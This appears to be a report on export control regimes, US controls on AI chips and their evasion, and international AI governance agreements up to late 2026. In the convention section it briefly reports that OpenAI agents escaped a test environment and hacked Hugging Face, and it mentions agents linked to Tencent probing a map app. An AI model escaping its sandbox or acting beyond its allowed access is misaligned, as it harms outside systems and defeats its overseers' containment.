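Consensus became much harder after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the members have still agreed on some changes to the control list. In December 2024 they agreed on new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in advanced 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). A year later they revised several entries and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a law firm's briefing, therefore goes too far in claiming that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to the list since the invasion.

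*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, gives a more balanced account. It reports that incremental updates continued in 2025 but a Russian veto stopped several additions. The blocked proposals covered some of the most important emerging technologies, including quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. Members deliberate in secret, so outsiders know about the vetoes mainly from other governments.

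Russia has also held up new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that says Russia has been obstructing admissions "for some time". Montenegro applied about ten years ago and says it meets all the conditions. Albania and Serbia are also waiting. Montenegro already follows the lists, so its exclusion probably matters less for security than the missing entries on chips and quantum computers.

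### Matching controls outside the regime

The Initial Elements do not prevent a member from controlling more than the lists require. In 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain and Canada began to require national licences for some of the blocked items. When several states adopt matching controls outside a regime that includes all the suppliers, the measures are called plurilateral controls.

The United States gave other governments a reason to adopt matching export controls by offering easier access to American technology. In September 2024 it required licences to export certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and 3D printers to almost every country, but created a licence exception for states with equivalent controls. For example, an American company can ship a cooling system for quantum computers to Japan without applying for a licence if the Commerce Department finds that Japan controls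 the same item. The company must still apply to sell it to a country without such a control. The Montreal Protocol used a similar incentive by keeping trade in CFCs open for states that joined.

EU law allows the Commission to add items to the common list only to reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted, and a proposal that Russia has blocked at Wassenaar does not create such a commitment. In a January 2024 policy paper, the Commission suggested that the member states could confirm the commitments themselves. They did so in May 2025, and on 8 September the Commission adopted a list with a new series of EU-only entries. The European Commission (2025) described these as commitments that member states had made "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the items were not on the Arrangement's list.

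This reasoning stretches the idea of an international commitment, but the alternative was national rules that differed across the EU. Most goods move freely within the EU, so a company refused a licence in Spain might have been able to export from a member state without the control. The list came into effect in November 2025, after member states had endorsed items that the regimes could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège (2025).

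The member states accepted a second set of commitments in April 2026. The resulting list extended the controls on chips and chipmaking and added items such as equipment for producing silicon carbide fibres. The National Law Review reports that it also dropped a control on general technology for quantum computers but kept the one on the machines. Norway, which is outside the EU, normally copies the EU list. The EU bans sales of everything on the list to Russia, with some exceptions, so Russia's veto did not protect its own access to these goods.

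### With or without Russia

Some specialists want to replace or supplement Wassenaar with a smaller regime. Kevin Wolf, a former US official who helped run American export controls, has argued since 2022 for a group of allies that produce the most advanced technology. These countries could act faster and control goods for reasons Wassenaar does not cover, such as human rights or long-term competition with China. Wassenaar's members also discuss sensitive technologies in front of Russian officials, whose government is trying to obtain many of them.

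Members cannot realistically expel Russia, because the Initial Elements have no procedure for expulsion and adding one would require Russia's consent. The other members could leave and form a new group, but they would lose a common list that dozens of national laws refer to and that members still update every year. India, Turkey, South Africa and Mexico belong to Wassenaar and might not join a group directed against Russia or China. Their companies could then supply what the new group's members refused to sell.

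A smaller group might sometimes disagree too. SIPRI notes that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because US policy changed. It also found no significant efforts that year to dismantle the existing regimes.

For now, governments use Wassenaar for routine revisions and agree on contested items in smaller groups. This works as long as the main producers of an item belong to the smaller group, as they do for the most advanced chipmaking tools. It would work badly for goods that Chinese companies make equally well. South Korea was due to chair Wassenaar's next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, when members were also to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

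### The other three regimes

Three older regimes control technology for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. None is based on a treaty, and all decide by consensus.

| Regime | Created | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 states | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological) | 1985 | 42 states and the EU | No | No |
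| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Yes | No |

The three older regimes have a stricter rule on undercutting. If one member has refused an export, another should consult it before approving an essentially identical one. Each government still makes its own final decision, but the one that refused can explain its reasons before the goods leave.

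They also set clearer standards for when to refuse an export. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group generally supply reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, though they exempted India in 2008 under American pressure. The missile regime has a strong presumption against exporting complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. In 2020 the United States decided to treat large but slow drones more leniently after failing to persuade the other members to change the rule, and none of them could stop it.

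Wassenaar's rules are weaker partly because of what it covers. Nearly all its members agree that other countries should not acquire nuclear weapons, but many of them make money by selling tanks and aircraft, and every state has a right to arm itself for defence.

The Australia Group, which does not include Russia or China, has continued to tighten its controls. It recently extended its control on automated DNA synthesisers to machines that can build chains of more than 500 bases, down from 1,500, according to the National Law Review. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes both countries, also updated its lists in 2025, so Russian membership does not block all updates. National authorities often combine the four regimes' lists into one, so most exporters never deal with the regimes separately. The EU does this in the list attached to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation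 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010).

### Do supplier regimes slow proliferation?

The best evidence comes from individual weapons programmes. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked with European companies on the Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km. After the missile regime began in 1987, Germany, Italy and other suppliers tightened their controls, and parts and expertise became harder to get. Egypt pulled out, and Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s. Export controls were only one cause. Argentina was also in an economic crisis, and its new president wanted better relations with Washington.

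Export controls achieved less where another supplier was available. North Korea, which belongs to none of the control regimes, sold missiles and missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Pakistan built its uranium enrichment plant in the 1970s and 1980s partly with European components, many of which were not on the control lists or fell just short of the listed specifications. Its chief procurer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, later sold the designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

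Determined states can also learn to make what they cannot buy. In a 2014 history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, the physicist R. Scott Kemp found that many had built working machines with modest resources and little or no foreign help. He concluded that governments could not rely on export controls to stop a state from enriching uranium. The controls can still raise the cost of a programme and delay it, which gives other governments more time to detect it and respond.

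There is less evidence about Wassenaar itself. Its aim of preventing destabilising accumulations is too vague to measure, and researchers cannot see the confidential reports that might show whether refusals kept goods from risky buyers. Russia's war in Ukraine offers a partial test of controls on dual-use goods, although the sanctions went much further than Wassenaar's lists. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. Most were ordinary electronics that had not needed an export licence before the war. Russia kept obtaining such parts through traders in China, Turkey and other countries, though often at higher prices and with delays.

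## Controls on AI chips: national law and coalitions of suppliers

In October 2022 the United States began to control exports of AI chips, the processors specialised for training or running AI models. It did not wait for the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on a common rule, which Russia could have blocked. The US controls depend on American law, on a rule that extends this law to goods made abroad, and on matching measures by a few other governments.

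### Why governments can control chips at all

Making an AI chip takes hundreds of steps, and for several of them the whole world depends on a few companies. This makes export controls more practical than they would otherwise be for a product that fits in a pocket and has mostly civilian uses.

| Country | Step | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, machines for etching and inspection | Nvidia, Synopsys, Applied Materials |
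| Netherlands | Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker |
| Japan | Machines that coat and develop silicon wafers, specialised chemicals | Tokyo Electron |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung |

China has companies working on all these steps, but they lag furthest in printing the finest circuits. A buyer refused by ASML cannot turn to another supplier, unlike Iran and Pakistan, which could turn to North Korea for missiles. But no country controls every step, so the United States needs the other suppliers' cooperation or some way to impose its rules on them.

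### The October 2022 rule and its reach abroad

The first rule required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. Three weeks earlier, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

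TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods exported from the United States would have missed them. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap by applying US export law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip with American software and orders it from TSMC, which etches it with American machines, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain such chips, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

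US officials can cut a company off from American machines and spare parts or fine its American business, even when they cannot easily arrest its factory managers in Taiwan. In 2023 the disk maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million hard drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Seagate made the drives outside the United States, but with equipment that brought them under an earlier version of the rule.

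### How the Dutch and Japanese measures came about

American equipment makers lost Chinese orders in October 2022 that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still accept. The United States had already persuaded the Netherlands in 2019 not to license exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China. It now wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to control older but still advanced equipment too. American officials argued that the machines would help China's military. They could also threaten to extend American law to ASML's machines, which contain American technology.

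In January 2023 officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding, which they have never published. In July Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Neither measure names China. Both are binding national law, although the understanding behind them seems to have been only political.

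The threat remained after they agreed. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing to some ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, and a year later the Netherlands took over licensing those machines. In December 2024 the United States added two foreign direct product rules on chipmaking, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The United States exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The September 2024 licence exception for quantum computers and other items also rewarded countries with matching controls.

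ASML could still sell its older machines to China. Chinese factories stocked up while they could, and sales to China made up more than a third of the company's revenue in 2024.

### Measuring a chip, and designing around the measure

US rules rate an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. The formula includes a 2 because each of these operations consists of a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a maker gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers.

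Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The A100's TPP is 4 percent above the threshold of 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times the threshold.

In 2022 the threshold applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, so the drafters expected slow links to make a chip much less useful. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing performance the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

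According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the October 2023 revision replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have split a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and packaged them together. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Sellers of chips in a "grey zone" below these limits had to notify the government first. The zone began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for those with a density of 3.2 or more.

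| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Could Nvidia sell it to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Until 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Until the 2023 revision |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Until April 2025 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the grey zone on both measures. It has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance but moves data to and from memory faster. Memory speed often matters more than processing performance when a company runs a finished model for its customers, so the H20 was good for running models despite being poor for training them. Any threshold based on a few technical features encourages this kind of redesign, and regulators can respond only after they have seen the new product.

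### Worldwide caps, then sales to China

The 2023 revision also extended licensing to more than 40 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through them. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licences worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although companies could earn exemptions by meeting security conditions. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models.

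Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were among the countries under the cap. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the older controls on China remained. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the administration did not say what would replace the rule.

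The policy on sales to China changed several times over the following months. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing performance and faster memory, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule allowed such sales case by case. Among other conditions, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

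By then, the government no longer based licensing decisions only on the risk that a buyer would misuse the goods. It also bargained over licences and earned money from granting them.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented Nvidia hardware in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, so the chips never entered China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly cover rented computing.

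The new rule comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that the centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. It equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

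Suppose a data centre operator in Japan owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence. If the Chinese company rents 300 more, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator must apply for one, even if the chips arrived years ago. Dividing the order among linked data centres doesn't avoid the requirement, because the rule adds them together. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or posts to customers is exempt.

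Exporters must keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule, though the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies worldwide.

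BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as advising that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also asked Congress for authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to grant it in January 2026, but the bill had not become law when the new rule appeared. A data centre that loses business could therefore argue in court that BIS has exceeded its powers.

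### Enforcement and smuggling

A person who deliberately breaks US export law can face up to 20 years in prison. A company can also face a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending equipment without licences through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

On 17 November the Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling since Trump returned to office. It also claimed that penalties across all export control cases had increased eighteen-fold, but it gave no dollar figures, and one or two large settlements could account for much of such a rise.

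In the largest of these cases, made public in March, prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to sell Chinese buyers billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted chips. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that they used a pass-through company and false documents, and set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. In other cases, prosecutors describe a similar route through Southeast Asia, with relabelled goods and companies that looked legitimate, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

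The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how slowly the US government can act. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 but did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to sell restricted goods to companies on that list. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Malaysia responded to the listing by telling its data centres not to serve Megaspeed or the six other companies listed with it.

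BIS's 2024 budget of about $191 million covered all its work, of which AI chips are a small part. It had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also contrasts the value of the smuggled chips with the much smaller sums available for enforcement.

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because the think tank had to extrapolate from reported deals. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. This figure is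 a minimum because the method misses any deal that left no document or witness. Neither estimate includes rented chips, which gave Chinese companies computing power without any smuggling.

### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's limited production of AI chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions worldwide. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. A senator's letter, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The companies would have had less reason to rent chips abroad if enough good ones had been available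 in China.

Some of China's production also depended on evasion. TSMC made processors, probably more than two million of them, for a customer that appears to have been buying for Huawei. The foreign direct product rule prohibited the sales, but TSMC could not comply with it while the customer concealed who would get the chips.

Critics argue that the controls speed up the development of Chinese replacements. Huawei, once a customer for foreign chips, became the main hope for domestic ones. In 2025 the Chinese government told data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. In October of that year Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He argued that losing the market deprived American companies of money for research and pushed Chinese programmers towards Huawei's software. The loss of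 revenue is probably smaller than it looks, since buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, but the effect on software may last longer.

China had been subsidising its chip industry in pursuit of self-sufficiency since well before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips that were still inferior. Relaxing the controls has not brought Chinese customers back. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence, and there had been few orders for it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Another possible reason is that Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. If the new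 rule largely ends these rentals, Chinese orders in 2027 should help to show which explanation is right.

The controls have also annoyed countries the United States wants on its side. The November rule adds obstacles for chip designers in Israel, which cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of approved status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Malaysia's quick cooperation over Megaspeed suggests that American pressure still works on governments that need the chips. It would work less well if those governments could buy comparable chips from Huawei.

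The evidence suggests that the controls delay the growth of China's computing capacity, though it is uncertain for how long, but also make China a more determined competitor. The delay is more valuable to those who expect the next few years of AI to be decisive than to those who expect the competition to last decades.

### Why China links chips to safety talks

The November rule took effect the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders. The dispute could affect the two countries' first dialogue on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

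From Beijing's point of view, the US government is trying to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models while asking China to discuss their dangers. BIS justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence uses, but it applies to almost any Chinese company that rents enough computing power, whatever the purpose. An agreement to limit training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, could therefore look like more of the same policy. If it froze both countries at their current levels, it would make the American lead permanent. China resists three-way nuclear limits for a similar reason.

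Methods of verifying such an agreement also raise suspicion. After US lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied that it did. A treaty might need some way to track chips, and China would have to believe that the United States would not use the tracking to enforce export controls.

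American officials could reply that China uses the same methods. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and then suspended them as part of a trade truce. Export controls also did not prevent earlier arms agreements. The United States negotiated both SALT treaties and the INF Treaty while CoCom restricted the technology that the Soviet Union could buy. But the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one during those talks, whereas China would enter talks on computing power well behind the United States and would blame it for part of the gap.

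Despite the dispute, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement did not require either country to give up any computing power, so it is little evidence of whether they could agree on a limit.

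## What governments and companies have agreed on AI so far

Governments have concluded one treaty on AI in general, and it has not entered into force. Their other agreements are political commitments, and the companies that build the models have made their own promises. No government has yet accepted a limit on how capable a model its companies may train.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Legal scholars regard it as the first binding international treaty on AI, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it deals more with harms such as a welfare office using a biased program than with the training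 of dangerous models.

If a government office uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit, the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires the government to ensure that rejected applicants can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. The government must also assess the program's risks to human rights and, "where appropriate", require tests before first use. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself.

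These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. The option was a compromise between the EU, which wanted the treaty to cover companies from the start, and the United States, which wanted each government to decide. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the unclear wording makes the law less predictable, a problem made worse by the large part private firms play in developing AI.

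The convention has three exemptions. It does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, whether an agency or a private contractor carries them out, although other international law still applies to them. The third exemption is for research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A party could reasonably argue that the convention covers tests that can affect outside systems in this way.

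Each party must give an independent domestic body the power to oversee compliance, and must report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes. The convention provides no inspectors, court or sanctions. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice without giving a reason, which is easier than leaving the NPT.

By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe (2026)). Entry into force requires five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably come from the fifteen other member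 states that have signed. Once both requirements are met, there is a three-month wait, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the remaining four ratifications came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Portfolio describes an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but so far it mainly lets governments express support for human rights in AI. Governments get credit for that support when they sign. Ratifying takes further work in ministries and parliaments, and would start the Conference of the Parties, which could develop shared expectations of what the vague wording requires. Two years is not a long delay by itself, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from signature to entry into force, though its terms were far more demanding and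 gave signatories more to prepare.

China did not take part in the negotiations, so it cannot sign. It could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, each ending with a declaration that none of them regards as binding. Different combinations of the leading countries have endorsed these declarations.

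| Summit | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. In Seoul, ministers said they would also work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, but they did not set any.

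The Paris summit shifted the emphasis to investment, access and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. It said that the text didn't adequately address national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance. In Delhi more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration largely about spreading the benefits of AI. More countries signed as the promises became easier to keep, which fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little change in their behaviour.

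Nobody checks whether governments do what these declarations say, and a government that ignores one may be questioned about it at the next summit but faces no other penalty. The meetings have still been useful. Bletchley led to a regular scientific report on AI risks, and Britain and the United States set up institutes that test new models, although the institutes largely depend on companies choosing to give them access.

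### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government included the point in its own account of the meeting. Neither government defined control in its account, so the term could cover a president who has three minutes to approve a strike that a computer recommends.

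Neither country can verify that the other is keeping the promise, because an inspector would have to examine the command system for nuclear weapons, which both countries guard more closely than almost anything else. The promise also required little change from either government, as neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It mattered mainly because the two governments had agreed on something about military AI at all.

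In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the United States announced as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They left the details of the channel for their meeting in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

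Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour before an unplanned lunch, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. The fullest American version came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who said that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

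The two accounts are compatible but have little in common. Bessent's version extends the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to all military decisions, which is a large step if both governments mean it. But "involved" is weaker than "control" and could describe an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. Press reports of the meeting mention neither an agreed text on AI nor settled details for the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

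### What an incident channel has to define

A telephone line between two capitals takes little time to set up. To be useful in a crisis, it needs agreed rules on when to call. The closest model is probably the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It lists the kinds of facility it covers and requires a state to notify others of an accident there that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material across a border and could affect another state's safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. An AI channel would need comparable answers to several questions:

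- What is an incident? The definition could cover an agent that breaks into a foreign network, the theft of a model's weights, or a model that helps somebody to make a weapon. It also needs a threshold of harm, or the channel will fill with trivial reports.
- Who has to know first? Most incidents begin inside companies, so a government can report them only if its own law or influence makes companies tell it.
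- How soon must a government call, and what must it disclose? An early warning will often be wrong about the cause, while a complete account could come too late and might reveal flaws that the other side could exploit.
- What must the other government do? It might have to acknowledge the message, search its own networks or order a company to shut something down.
- Can the recipient use the report against the sender, for instance as grounds for sanctions or new export controls?

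A recent case shows how hard the first two questions are. In October 2026 security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times, Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. The harm seems to have been slight and the cause was disputed, so officials in Beijing could reasonably have disagreed about whether to call Washington. They might not even have known about it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

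American laboratories have disclosed more incidents than Chinese ones, so a duty to report might at first produce far more American calls than Chinese ones. The United States could then suspect China of hiding incidents, even if China had few to report. Calls also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls.

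Until the governments settle these questions, neither owes the other a call about any particular event, and silence would not breach anything.

### The call for control of frontier AI

Governments outside the two leading AI powers have asked for more than has been agreed so far. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two political leaders supported it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

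The call asks companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give evaluators enough access to judge a model's risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks the UN's members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

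The call does not define those thresholds, create the institution or ask for a slowdown. It is a political commitment at most, and much of it is addressed to others. Testing will be mandatory only where a government requires it by law. The EU is the signatory best placed to do that because its AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models sold there to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

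The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call at its launch. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, and all four countries have a veto in the UN Security Council, so an institution created without them could study frontier AI but would struggle to enforce anything. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call. The head of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed such appeals but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

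### What companies have promised

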